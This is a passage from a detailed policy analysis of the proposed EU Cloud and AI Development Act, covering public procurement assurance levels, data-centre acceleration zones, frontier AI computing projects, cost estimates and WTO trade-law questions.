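The third system is a database of wanted people that border guards might check at every crossing. External border management is one of the listed areas, but the Act doesn't attach a level to it. The Commission's method would have to explain how states should use the highest level for their most critical activities, "including, but not limited to, defence". The database would need level 4, the highest, only if the state or the Commission placed it in that group. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* says only that defence and national-security work may fall within level 4 after a risk assessment. If the database held EU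 classified information, it would in practice need at least level 3, because recital 62 reserves hosting such information for levels 3 and 4.

EU agencies and national authorities often share responsibility for border systems. When they do, they must consider assessing the activity together, but a joint assessment isn't mandatory. A state that ran the database on its own servers wouldn't be buying a cloud service, so the purchasing duty probably wouldn't apply.

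### When a buyer could choose an unrecognised service

Article 30 allows exceptions in three situations, if the buyer can justify them:

- No service in the Commission's public repository can do the job, and no reasonable alternative exists. The buyer can't bring this about by writing an artificially narrow specification.
- The buyer held a similar tender within the previous year and received no suitable bids.
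- Recognised services would be disproportionately expensive.

Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) calls the exceptions "very narrow". That description fits the first exception, but the third could be much wider because the Act doesn't set a threshold for what counts as a disproportionate cost.

The Commission's impact assessment gives some idea of the costs buyers might cite. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports estimated costs of €7.3 million to €8.6 million for a medium-sized body such as a national agency, and €16.6 million to €18.6 million for a ministry. The impact assessment describes the cost of moving existing systems as "more difficult to estimate". It also predicts that public authorities could save between €21 billion and €61 billion over ten years, with a significant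 share coming from joint European purchasing. A hospital that buys alone could argue that it would bear the costs without the savings from joint purchasing.

Unlike under France's SREN law, each buyer would decide for itself whether it qualified for an exception, and the exceptions have no end date. Rival bidders could challenge a buyer's use of an exception in court. This would probably be the main check, because the Act provides for fines on providers but not on public buyers.

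An exception could also reduce protection more than necessary. If a border agency needed level 4 and found only level 3 services, Article 30 would let it buy an unrecognised service. The article does not require it to choose the highest level available.

The main duty is loosely worded too. Buyers whose activities matter to public order must choose a service at "level 2, 3 or 4", but Article 30 doesn't require it to be the level their government selected. Taken literally, the article would let an agency that needed level 4 buy a level 2 service. Recital 64 refers to the "appropriate level", so the Commission clearly intended buyers to follow their government's selection, and the legislature could add this requirement to the article in a few words.

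### The deadlines

Suppose the Act entered into force on 1 January 2028 and every government used all the time it had.

- 1 January 2029: Governments complete their first assessments, and the purchasing duties begin to apply.
- 1 April 2029: Governments send their results to the Commission.
- 1 January 2030: Public bodies finish moving to the services that the assessments require.
- 1 January 2031: Governments complete their second assessments, which are due every two years.

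Twelve months is a short time to move to a recognised service. Recognition at the higher levels takes about four months after an audit, so public bodies might have few services to choose from until the middle of 2029, which would leave them about six months to move. France's Health Data Hub missed a two-year target for leaving Microsoft by several years. Article 29 requires governments to take account of technical feasibility and continuity of service, but only within the twelve-month limit.

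Level 1 has no transition period, because the twelve months apply only when a risk assessment requires the move, and level 1 is for activities that the assessment has left out. Article 30 requires the public bodies concerned to "use" recognised services, which could cover contracts they signed years earlier. The Commission mentions "notable exceptions" for rules that need more time in the financial statement attached to the proposal, but the article on the Act's application contains no exceptions.

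### How much demand would fall at each level?

Level 1 would probably cover most public activities. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, 2026) puts its share at about 70%, leaving about 30% for the other three levels combined.

A figure of about 1% for level 4 has no clear source. The European Commission gives no shares by level in the executive summary of its impact assessment. Recital 52 says only that levels 3 and 4 may be necessary "in some specific cases", which would fit a share of 5% as well as 1%.

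All such figures are forecasts of decisions that 27 governments and the EU institutions have yet to make. Warso and Irion's figure also measures activities rather than spending. A single defence system can cost more than a hundred museum websites, so the higher levels could account for well over 30% of public spending on cloud services. They could also account for much less if governments keep their most sensitive systems on their own servers.

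### Could the duty extend to private companies?

Article 31 lets companies in the most critical NIS2 sectors, such as banks, energy suppliers and private hospitals, carry out assessments similar to those of governments. The assessments are voluntary, and companies can ignore the results. The Commission expects some companies to follow the public sector anyway, because those in regulated industries tend to copy what the state requires of itself.

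The assessments could later become compulsory for some private companies. Article 31(3) would let the Commission adopt delegated acts that oblige companies in highly critical sectors to assess their cloud services and specify the measures they "shall take". Recital 85 calls these "risk mitigation measures". The Commission would first have to consult member states and show that specific circumstances justified the step.

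The article doesn't specify those measures. Some possible measures wouldn't restrict which supplier a company chooses. For example, the Commission could require banks to hold their own encryption keys or to test a plan for leaving their provider.

The Commission's power to order a bank to buy a level 2 or level 3 service is less certain. A government's assessment ends with the choice of a level, and a company's assessment is supposed to be similar. But Article 31 doesn't mention the levels, and a delegated act can supplement only the non-essential parts of a law. Making Europe's banks replace their cloud providers would be a major political and economic decision, and a court would probably expect the Parliament and the Council to have made it explicitly.

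The Commission's accompanying documents suggest that it intends more than a voluntary scheme. In the executive summary, it describes its preferred option as a "mandatory support framework" with measures for private companies in these sectors. In the explanatory memorandum, it lists the same companies among those that will bear the cost of complying with the Act. Yet Article 31 imposes no duty on them until the Commission adopts a delegated act, and the Act has no penalty for a company that then disobeys. The financial groups that fought the ownership conditions in EUCS feared this kind of extension, so they have reason to watch the final wording of Article 31 closely.

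### Fifteen points for European added value

The assurance levels would determine which services a public body may buy, and Article 32 could affect which of those services wins the contract. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to award marks for the bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI industry. They would consider the use of European software, hardware and research, and whether the work strengthens Europe's security of supply.

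In recital 67, the Commission suggests giving the added-value criterion at most 15 out of 120 points. The other 105 would cover price and the rest of the quality assessment. The criterion changes the winner only when the European bidder's lead on added value is larger than its rival's lead on everything else.

| Bidder | Price and other quality, out of 105 | European added value, out of 15 | Total, out of 120 |
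|---|---|---|---|
| Elm, using mostly European technology | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Maple, using mostly American technology | 88 | 3 | 91 |

Maple leads by 8 points before the buyer considers added value, but Elm scores 9 more than Maple on that criterion and wins by one. If Maple had received 5 points for added value instead of 3, it would have won. Added value could not make up a deficit of 15 points or more, which is about 14% of the other marks.

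The effect on price can be larger than that percentage. Suppose 50 of the 105 points depend on price, and each bidder's price score is 50 times the lowest price divided by its own price. If the two bids were otherwise equal, Elm's 9-point advantage would offset a price up to 22% higher than Maple's. A full 15-point advantage would offset a price up to 43% higher.

Maple might object that the criterion decided the result, although Article 32 requires it to be "ancillary and not decisive". But a criterion that could never change the winner would be useless, so a court would more likely ask whether its weight was small compared with the others. Fifteen points would probably pass, but a buyer that awarded 40 would be in a weaker position, even though the figure in the recital is only a suggestion.

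It is also unclear which tenders the rule covers. Article 32 applies only to "innovative" services but does not define the word, and recital 67 leaves it out. A contract for ordinary email might therefore fall under the recital but not the article.

An American company could earn points under the criterion by using European chips or building on EU-funded research, because the criterion doesn't reward European ownership as such. Article 33 favours smaller firms more directly, by setting governments the objective of awarding at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. Governments must report every year on how these companies fare, but the article sets no consequence for missing the target.

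### Would the public-order test preserve the status quo?

Warso works for Open Future, a policy organisation that supports open-source technology, and Irion teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam. In their November 2026 report, they argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up an open-source European alternative. They write that the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a matter of sovereignty but deals with it using information security methods.

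The difference shows when many small buyers depend on one supplier. Suppose 500 towns run their office software on the same American service. A security assessment of any one town would find little threat to public order, so each would stay at level 1, even though a shutdown of the service would paralyse local government across the country. Article 29 doesn't require governments to assess the 500 contracts together, but it allows them to. A government could treat local administration as one activity and rely on recital 50, which counts dependence on a supplier among the risks.

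Article 29 applies its criteria to the whole assessment, including the decision about which activities to identify. Warso and Irion therefore overstate the effect of the public-order threshold when they say it keeps level 1 activities from being assessed against those criteria. The difference is small in practice, because the criteria on foreign access and disruption measure only harm to public order. A town whose only problem was overpaying, or being unable to afford to leave its provider, would be unlikely to meet them. Warso and Irion want to drop the threshold or at least define it broadly.

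They also warn that level 1 could become a ceiling instead of a minimum. The Commission's explanatory memorandum calls it a minimum, and Article 30 doesn't forbid a tourist board from asking for level 3. But asking for level 3 would exclude most foreign-controlled bidders, and the Act relies on the need to protect public order to justify such exclusions under trade rules. A tourist board could hardly claim that need, so a cautious one would stay at level 1. This matters in France, where a pending bill would extend SecNumCloud-style requirements to local authorities. Warso and Irion would expressly allow higher levels for activities that don't concern public order.

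Their other concerns are mostly accurate descriptions of the proposal.

| Concern | What the proposal provides | Warso and Irion's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| American "sovereign clouds" could qualify for level 2 | Possible, depending on how strictly auditors apply the safeguards | No separate remedy |
| Level 3 could open to more foreign-controlled providers after the Act is law | Yes, if the Commission approves their country | A public consultation and a published assessment of each condition |
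| Providers could train AI on public bodies' files | The ban covers data generated by using the service, and only AI systems with foreign operators | No training on any customer data without the public body's explicit permission |
| Dependence on foreign hardware | The levels ignore hardware, which counts only towards added value | Assess critical hardware and its supply chain |
| The Commission has too much power | It can change a government's chosen level, approve countries and settle disputes over recognition | An independent board of national authorities |
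| Reliance on a single provider | Governments must consider using several | Make several providers the default |
| Weak support for open source | Governments must encourage it | An "open source first" rule |

The proposed board would make it harder for a foreign government to win approval for its providers by offering concessions in trade talks. Including hardware would expose a real dependence, but a strict rule could be as unattainable as SEAL-4 in the Commission's purchasing framework.

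Warso and Irion's prediction is most convincing for the 70% of activities they place at level 1. A town could renew its contract with an American-owned provider as long as the equipment, files and telemetry stayed in the EU. For the other activities, the outcome depends on choices the Act leaves open. If most governments chose level 2 and auditors were lenient, American providers could keep much of that work too. If governments chose level 3 for hospitals, courts and tax records, those providers would lose that work unless the Commission approved the United States.

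## What would the Act do about data centres and AI computing capacity?

The Act would speed up permits for data centres in designated zones, let the Commission give selected projects a special status, and reserve time on public supercomputers for a few advanced AI projects. It would also let public bodies share spare computing capacity with one another. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity, but no article sets that target or funds construction. American companies could build in the zones on the same terms as European ones, and no condition would limit what AI work they do there.

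### Tripling from what?

The goal of tripling capacity comes from the AI Continent Action Plan, a European Commission strategy of April 2025 that allowed five to seven years, according to the Commission's impact assessment. The Act's accompanying documents give different deadlines. The explanatory memorandum again allows five to seven years, which would mean 2031 to 2033 if the period starts with the proposal. In the financial statement, the Commission wants capacity to "at least triple" by 2030. Under both documents, capacity should also match the EU's needs by 2035.

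Capacity would have to grow by about 17% a year to triple in seven years, and about 25% a year to triple in five. Tripling between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 would take growth of about 28% a year.

Neither document gives the current capacity in megawatts or the size of the expected shortfall. Until the Commission sets a baseline and a starting date, nobody can check whether the EU is on course.

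The Commission plans to measure capacity mainly in megawatts of IT load, the electrical power available to the servers, excluding cooling. This is useful for planning power grids but is a poor guide to AI capacity, because a megawatt of new AI chips does far more AI computing than a megawatt of old office servers. The Commission would therefore also measure computing power in FLOPs, a measure of how many calculations the machines can perform.

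Existing data centres could also provide more computing capacity. In Annex I, the European Commission sets research goals of raising average server use towards 50% and cutting the energy overhead for cooling and other equipment to 15% of what the computers use. If average server use were 25%, raising it to 50% would double the servers' output without new data centres.

The Commission argues that the shortage pushes European companies onto the infrastructure of foreign hyperscalers. This treats a lack of capacity and dependence on foreign companies as one problem. A hyperscaler's data centre in Frankfurt counts as EU capacity, so the EU could triple its capacity and still depend on the same three companies. The financial statement lists the share of capacity owned by European providers as something to track, but the measures for building data centres don't depend on it.

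The Commission expects to spend about €35 million from the EU budget on the whole Act between 2028 and 2034, and nearly three-quarters of that would pay for staff. Almost all the money for data centres and AI computing capacity would therefore have to come from other sources.

### Acceleration zones

Article 10 would require every member state where data-centre capacity is being built to designate at least one acceleration zone, which could include the site of a closed power station. At present, a company that wants to build a data centre on such a site may have to approach separate authorities about planning, water, noise and emissions.

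Before any company applied, the government would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the zone as a whole. It would issue a single baseline permit covering the approvals that data centres there need. A company would apply only for what is specific to its installation, perhaps its backup generators. The authorities would have 12 months to decide after receiving a complete application. A single information point would help the company with all the paperwork.

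Article 13 sets no consequence for missing the 12-month limit. The baseline permit also doesn't cover the grid connection, which can take years in crowded areas, so a company could have permission to build long before it had electricity. The Commission proposes to address this through better planning, with governments analysing each zone's energy needs at least every three years, where appropriate. Grid operators would have to take the results into account.

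Governments choosing a zone would have to consider the power supply, network connections, possible uses for waste heat and environmental effects, and they should prefer previously developed land. A site could be poor on one of these factors and still become a zone. Governments that set sustainability requirements would have to use the EU's existing indicators, such as energy and water use, but the Act wouldn't set a minimum level of performance.

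None of the conditions concerns who owns the operator. Governments would have to allocate resources in the zone on fair and non-discriminatory terms and prevent companies from reserving land or power only to keep rivals out. A government that refused Microsoft a site only because it is American would have trouble justifying that under the Act, although national law on foreign investment might give it other grounds. The operator also would not have to tell anyone who its customers are or whether they train AI models there.

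The timetable is flawed because governments would have to designate their zones within six months of the Act's entry into force, but the Act would start to apply only after a year. A reluctant government could argue that the duty didn't yet bind it when the deadline passed.

### Strategic projects chosen by the Commission

Every data centre in a zone would count as "strategic" under a separate proposed regulation on environmental assessments, which offers faster procedures. Article 14 uses the same word for a different status, which the Commission could give to a data centre anywhere in the EU after an open call. The project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

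- It directly supports essential public functions such as research, healthcare or public safety.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid stable, for example through large clean-energy and storage facilities on the same site.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major shortage of computing capacity in its area and contributes significantly to the local economy.

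An American-owned data centre with an unusually efficient cooling system and a large battery could qualify. The criterion on European chips is about where the equipment comes from, regardless of who owns the building. Only the criterion on public functions concerns what the computers are used for, and projects don't have to meet it, so a data centre used entirely to train a commercial AI model would be eligible if it met two of the others.

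The value of the status is uncertain because Article 14 grants no money or quicker permits. The benefits appear in the recitals. Member states may support strategic projects within EU state aid rules, and EU programmes should fund them. Projects that meet the conditions of the planned European Competitiveness Fund should also receive its quality seal. Since a recital can't create a right to funding, applicants would depend on what the next EU budget offers from 2028.

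The designation would last for the project's expected lifetime. The Commission could withdraw it if the project stopped meeting the criteria or had obtained it with incorrect information.

### What would the Commission monitor?

Article 15 would require the Commission to monitor the computing capacity available in the EU, the demand for data centres and the gap between the two. The Commission would also identify underserved areas, which governments could then turn into acceleration zones. Governments would probably choose the first zones without these findings, since they are supposed to do so before the monitoring begins.

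The article doesn't specify what to measure, but the European Commission lists indicators in the financial statement.

| Subject | What the Commission plans to track |
|---|---|
| Amount of capacity | Megawatts in each member state, total FLOPs for general and AI-optimised computing, and the EU's share of world capacity |
| Use | How much of the capacity is in use |
| Location | The share of new capacity outside existing hubs |
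| Ownership | The share of capacity that European providers own |
| Investment | Yearly public and private spending on data centres |
| Individual customers and AI models | Nothing |

These are all totals, shares or averages. They could show that Spain's AI capacity had doubled, but not which company had bought the chips or what it was training. Article 15 doesn't require a register of data centres or their users. It doesn't forbid the Commission from collecting figures for each facility, though, and the Commission would probably need some to calculate the totals.

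It is also unclear where the data would come from. The Commission plans to order a study every year, with its own staff setting the method and checking the results. It also wants to reuse existing statistics. The obvious source is the yearly reports on installed power and energy use that larger data centres file under the Energy Efficiency Directive. Those reports wouldn't show unmet demand, such as that of a company that gave up because it couldn't find space.

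Article 15 gives the Commission no power to demand figures from operators, whereas Article 29 lets it request information from cloud providers when it prepares guidance on public-order assessments. A hyperscaler that considered the size of its AI chip stock a trade secret could apparently decline to take part in the yearly study, and the study's total for AI computing capacity would then be partly an estimate.

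Article 15 ties the monitoring to the Digital Decade programme, the EU's list of digital targets for 2030. This is odd because the programme has a target for small computing sites close to users but none for data-centre capacity. The Commission promises to review the targets and may recommend measures to close the gap, but a country that fell behind would face no penalty under the Act.

### AI factories and gigafactories

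Most of the capacity covered so far would be private. The EU also shares in public supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which it runs with participating countries. The EU helps pay for the machines and in return controls part of their computing time.

AI factories are centres built around these supercomputers, with specialists who help companies and researchers use them. EuroHPC had selected 19 by October 2025. Its 2025 access rules let start-ups and smaller companies use the machines for free for innovation projects. Newcomers could request a small trial allocation, and more experienced teams could request up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) through a fast procedure. Larger requests went through a fuller review.

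The planned AI gigafactories would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in 2025 and planned to support up to five sites from a €20 billion fund, alongside private investors. Its June 2026 proposal describes the deployment of AI factories and gigafactories as "ongoing", but the Commission does not say there how many gigafactories it has chosen or how much progress any of them has made.

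The Act would leave both programmes largely as they are. Governments' national cloud and AI strategies, due a year after the Act entered into force, would have to include investment in the programmes. The European Commission explains in its impact assessment that the two programmes concentrate on high-performance computing and don't meet the need for capacity spread across the EU. The acceleration zones are meant to fill that gap.

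### Frontier AI priority projects

The Act would intervene in AI development most directly by giving selected projects a new claim on the public supercomputers. Under Article 8, the Commission could recognise a "frontier AI priority project" after an open call. The Act defines frontier AI as models, or systems built on them, that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "approach, reach or exceed" the state of the art. A European project could therefore qualify without overtaking the leading American models.

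In Annex I, the European Commission describes work on models that reason better, act more on their own, and handle several types of data, such as text and images. The Commission singles out cybersecurity as a priority in the Act.

At least three member states must take part and pool computing time and other resources. The project must be run by a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body that governments create for joint digital projects, or by another entity eligible for EU funding. Mistral couldn't qualify on its own, but it might lead or join a project if three governments backed it.

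Article 8 has no cap on foreign ownership. A subsidiary of an American company might be able to take part, but some EU funding programmes can exclude foreign-controlled companies on security grounds, and the article doesn't specify which programme's rules would apply. The article also doesn't require safety tests or reports on how a project uses its computing time. Any such duties would have to come from other law, such as the AI Act, or from the terms of the call.

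Article 9 would then oblige the EU to at least match the computing time that member states contribute, as far as its share of EuroHPC time allows. If M is the states' contribution and A is the suitable time the EU has available, the EU must provide at least the smaller of the two:

EU contribution ≥ min(M, A)

Suppose France gives a project 5 million GPU-hours, Germany 3 million and Spain 2 million, for a total of 10 million. If the EU has 15 million available, it must add at least 10 million, and the project gets 20 million or more. If the EU has only 4 million available, the project gets 14 million. For comparison, Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

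The matching rule would redistribute time on machines that researchers and start-ups also want to use, without adding any chips. The recitals protect projects that already have an allocation, so a priority project might have to wait for time to become free or for new machines to open. It would then have a stronger claim than most other users, since the EU and member states need only "endeavour" to provide enough computing for industrial AI, robotics and public services.

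### Sharing spare capacity between public bodies

Public bodies often buy enough servers for their busiest weeks and leave some idle for the rest of the year. The EuroCloud Federation would let them lend that capacity to one another. For example, a city tax office could borrow servers from a university hospital in another country during tax filing season.

Membership would be voluntary and open only to public sector bodies and EU institutions. The Commission would run a platform with a catalogue of available services and tools for moving work between members. Before lending capacity, a member would have to show the Commission that it owns the hardware, provides the service itself and has suitable security measures. A ministry that rented servers from AWS couldn't lend its unused capacity to a town.

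A member could own the hardware through a separate company, but only if it controlled that company and no private investor held a direct stake. More than 80% of the company's work would also have to be tasks assigned by the member. These limits are meant to keep private providers from winning public business without a tender. Lenders could charge only the extra cost of sharing, and the arrangement would then fall outside procurement law.

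Members would also pay for the platform. The European Commission expects the yearly fee to start at about €75,000 and fall to around €30,000 as more bodies join. Its 2029 revenue forecast of €2.94 million implies about 39 paying members. The Commission treats this as 40% of those that could join, which would put the potential membership at roughly 100. It seems to have national computing centres and large agencies in mind, since few towns would pay €75,000 a year for occasional access to spare servers.

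The ownership rule covers hardware but not software, so a shared service could run on American software. It is also unclear whether the service would need a Union assurance level. Under Article 30, bodies without public-order tasks must "use" recognised services, while bodies with such tasks must "procure" them. The Commission says sharing is not procurement, so the article, read literally, might require a recognised service for a town that borrows servers for its museum website but not for a court that borrows them for case files.

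## Would the Act reduce dependence, and who disputes it?

The Act would probably move some sensitive public contracts to European providers. The Commission hopes it will double their market share, but that is unlikely unless private companies also switch. The Commission's scrutiny board twice rejected the economic case before accepting it in 2026. American technology companies call the proposal discriminatory, while some European politicians and researchers think it does too little for European technology. In early December 2026, the Parliament and the Council were still working on their amendments.

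### The economic case and the scrutiny board

For each version of the Act it considered, the Commission had to assume how much market share European providers would gain, how much the risks of dependence would fall, and how much more a sovereign service would cost than an ordinary one.

Its forecast that public authorities would save €21 billion to €61 billion relies on these assumptions. The lower figure would cover the costs of about 2,600 national agencies at roughly €8 million each, so the result depends heavily on how many public bodies would have to change provider.

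The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) contains three verdicts. After its January 2026 meeting, the board rejected the first version and called its benefit-to-cost ratios "not plausible". It also asked why small European providers would use energy more efficiently than the hyperscalers.

The Commission's officials submitted a new version in February, and the board rejected that too. It found that the results seemed to depend mainly on assumptions the officials admitted were arbitrary, including the gains in market share and the extra cost of sovereign services. The board asked how many public bodies would have to buy sovereign services, which of those services European providers didn't yet offer, and how long substitutes would take to develop. A second rejection is normally final, although the department in charge can ask the Commission's political leaders whether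 to continue.

The board gave a positive opinion on the third version, submitted on 30 April, but still wanted the summary of costs and benefits to include the cost of moving existing systems. The board judges the quality of the analysis, so its approval doesn't confirm the forecasts. The savings estimate is best read as a scenario that depends on the Commission's assumptions.

### How far could public buying shift the market?

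European providers had 15% of the market in 2022, so doubling their share would bring them to 30%, about where they were in 2017. The European Commission estimates that the market was worth around €70 billion in 2022 and expects it to exceed €200 billion by 2028. A 30% share of a €200 billion market would earn European providers €60 billion, nearly six times the roughly €10 billion implied by their 2022 share.

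Public contracts alone could hardly produce that growth. According to *Cloud*, the German trade press report, the Commission expects 70% of government data to need only level 1, 20% level 2 and 9% level 3, which leaves about 1% for level 4. The scrutiny board asked the Commission to discuss how representative its percentages were.

Suppose public bodies account for a fifth of European cloud spending, buy everything from American providers today and divide their spending between the levels in those proportions. If all spending at levels 3 and 4 moved to European providers, their market share would rise by two percentage points, to 17%. If level 2 spending moved as well, their share would reach 21%. To reach 30%, three-quarters of all public spending would have to move, including much of the spending at level 1, which American companies could still win. Assuming that public bodies buy everything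 from American providers also overstates the possible gain, because French public bodies already place about 70% of their orders in the national cloud catalogue with French providers.

The Commission's hopes therefore depend largely on private customers. Some may copy the public sector, and the market for sovereign services is growing anyway. Gartner, a research firm the Commission cites, forecasts that sovereign infrastructure services will grow 38% a year over five years. A European provider could also use steady public contracts to pay for the tools that private customers want, much as AWS did with its early contracts from American agencies.

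More data centres wouldn't necessarily help European providers. The European Commission estimates that the EU had 12.4 gigawatts of capacity in commercial data centres in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than customers wanted. But it expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028. They often lease new buildings before construction ends, so they could take much of the space that faster permits would make available.

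Connect Europe (2026), the association of large European telecom operators, fears that a few large companies will secure the sites and power in the acceleration zones. It wants the Commission to consider European control when it selects strategic projects. The association's members would gain from such a rule, but the Commission's figures on demand support their argument. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law worry about the environmental and social effects of rapid construction, according to the university's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026).

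### Fewer services and higher prices

A public buyer that excludes American providers has fewer services to choose from. The European Commission accepts that customers need to combine several European providers to match the range and quality of one hyperscaler. A hospital might have to buy storage from one company, a database from another and AI tools from a third, then employ people to make them work together.

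Prices could also rise. LeMagIT puts the extra cost of French qualified services at 30%. As a rough guide, if 30% of public spending moved to services that cost 30% more, the total bill would rise by 9%. If only the 10% at levels 3 and 4 moved, it would rise by 3%. But a hospital that had to move all its systems would pay the full 30% more.

The Commission responds that joint purchasing would lower prices and that an exception would let buyers avoid disproportionate costs. But Techzine, a Dutch technology publication, points out that organisations could use this exception to stay with AWS, Microsoft or Google. A strict reading of the exception would reduce dependence on these providers, but buyers would face higher costs.

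techUK, a trade association for British companies, estimates that the Act would cost the British economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years. techUK assumes that British firms would lose access to public contracts at levels 3 and 4, and adds 10% for private customers that follow the public sector.

This estimate looks too high. It comes to about £4 billion a year, roughly half of what all European providers, including British ones, earned from cloud infrastructure in the region in 2024. It could be right only if it covers much more than infrastructure, such as software and consulting. techUK also equates the loss with 41% to 47% of Britain's projected economic growth over the same period. That would mean the British economy grows by only about £48 billion in five years, which is closer to its growth in an ordinary year. British firms could still suffer real losses, especially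 those that sell to European defence ministries.

### Too much discrimination, or too little?

The most forceful opposition comes from CCIA Europe, a trade association whose American parent's members include Amazon and Google. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), published on the day of the proposal, CCIA objects that the Act would exclude trusted providers because of where they are headquartered, and that 27 governments could each decide differently which providers to exclude. It wants technical security tests instead.

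The Commission denies that it wants to shut anyone out. *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that a senior official described the aim as making sovereignty measurable, in response to fears of "kill switches". American companies could compete at the lower levels, but at level 3 their ownership would disqualify them, however good their security, unless the Commission approved the United States.

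CCIA replies that no major technology-producing country could meet the conditions for approval, and that the EU couldn't either. It is probably right about the EU, which imposes sanctions and controls exports of sensitive technology. But this doesn't make the conditions hypocritical, because they are meant to protect European services from other governments' orders, and a European ministry has much less to fear from sanctions that its own government helped to adopt. CCIA's point does show that the conditions would have to allow for ordinary sanctions laws if the Commission wanted to approve any country.

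A technical test alone wouldn't deal with the risk, since even a perfectly secure company can receive a court order. The United States applies the same reasoning to its own secrets. An American company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't normally get clearance for classified work until it has reduced that influence, for example by handing its management to government-approved American citizens. The American rules cover a narrower field than the Act, but they let foreign owners qualify even for very sensitive work. At level 3, the Act would offer a foreign owner no such arrangement without approval of its home country.

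Others complain that the Act gives European companies too little help. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, says European companies are asking for customers rather than subsidies, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. He and his colleague Diego Solier want public bodies to buy more from European providers than the Commission proposed. CISPE, the European cloud association, had already complained that the Commission's purchasing framework rewarded foreign companies for investing in Europe. Warso and Irion expect the Act to preserve the status quo.

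The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different levels. American companies could lose nearly everything at levels 3 and 4, while European companies would gain little protection at level 1, where most contracts are likely to be.

### Dependence that would remain

Even a level 3 service could depend on American chips, software and AI models, so the practical question is whether Europe can develop alternatives.

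The European Commission proposed a revised Chips Act alongside the cloud proposal, but its plans for AI models are more modest. According to *Cloud*, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that Europe doesn't have to develop the most advanced technology to gain the most value from it. She wants European industry to build specialised models from its own data. That may be sensible economic policy, but ministries that want the best general-purpose models would probably keep using American ones.

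The Dutch government plans to reduce its dependence by building its own cloud from open-source software in existing government data centres, according to Legal 500's *De overheid bouwt haar eigen cloud* (2026). It expects to run the first pilot applications by the end of 2026, begin moving systems in 2027 and extend the service across government between 2028 and 2030. A state-run cloud gives the government more control over its software than a contract with a cloud provider does, but it creates little demand for the European cloud companies that the Act is supposed to strengthen.

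### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement is the main legal obstacle to excluding American bidders. It binds only the governments that have joined, which include the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. Each member lists the public bodies and services it opens to bidders from the others, and the EU's list includes computer services. The agreement applies only to contracts above certain values.

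For these contracts, Article IV requires a government to treat foreign bidders no worse than domestic ones. It also forbids treating one locally established company worse than another because of foreign ownership. If a public hospital in Lyon rejected an Irish company only because Americans owned it, France would appear to breach this rule.

The EU would then need an exception. Article III:2(a) permits measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety" if they don't discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a restriction on trade. The European Commission based the Act's public-order test on this exception.

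No WTO panel has ruled on Article III:2(a) of the procurement agreement, so lawyers have to look to similar exceptions in other agreements. The closest is in the WTO's agreement on trade in services, where a footnote limits the public order exception to "genuine and sufficiently serious" threats to a fundamental interest of society. The procurement agreement has no such footnote, so supporters of the Act can argue that the agreement's signatories deliberately kept a broader exception. Opponents can reply that the same words should mean the same thing in both agreements, and that monopoly prices, which the Commission counts among the risks to public order, wouldn't be serious enough.

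Whether a measure is "necessary" depends on how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade. The EU could lose if a less restrictive measure would protect the hospital equally well. The United States could point out that the Act accepts foreign owners with safeguards at level 2, and argue that if those safeguards work, excluding foreign owners at level 3 is unnecessary. The EU could answer that the safeguards leave some risk, and that governments may demand more protection for their most sensitive work. That argument is stronger for a database of police informants than for ordinary hospital records.

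The ban on arbitrary discrimination could cause more trouble. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American laws against online gambling were necessary to protect public morals or public order. The United States still lost on discrimination, because it hadn't shown that its ban on remote betting on horse races applied equally to American companies. The Act has a similar weakness. A British-owned provider with no American business could not reach level 3, but a French-owned provider that does a lot of business in the United States could, even though an American court might be able to give it orders.

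An opponent could also cite the two market-access conditions for approving a foreign country as evidence that the Act is partly a trade measure. Moving them out of Article 18 would strengthen the EU's case but remove a bargaining tool.

The points for European added value face a separate objection. The procurement agreement forbids buyers from considering "offsets", defined as conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. Points for European software and hardware look very much like offsets. The public-order exception would be hard to use, because the points could also apply to a contract for a tourism website. Buyers could avoid the problem by using the points only for contracts that the agreement doesn't cover.

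Governments have more freedom in purchases that are indispensable for national security or defence, where Article III:1 lets each of them take the action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

Only governments can bring a WTO case, but a rejected company could challenge a tender in a national court, because the EU's procurement directive entitles bidders covered by the agreement to equal treatment. A WTO case brought by the United States might never reach a final ruling. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, and the United States hasn't joined the substitute procedure that the EU and others set up.

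### Pressure from Washington

Retaliation is therefore a more immediate risk than a ruling. Marcelin notes that the US government was pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules well before the Commission proposed the Act. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American technology companies. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named SAP, Mistral and Capgemini among the companies that do well in the American market.

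Those threats concerned earlier laws, but the same tools could be used against the Act. All three companies have an interest in European cloud sovereignty. For example, Mistral takes part in one of the Commission's cloud contracts, and Capgemini owns part of Bleu. The EU would have to weigh their American sales against the public contracts they might gain at home. It could also offer to approve the United States for level 3 as part of a wider trade deal, although approval is supposed to depend on the six legal conditions.

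### What the Parliament's rapporteurs want

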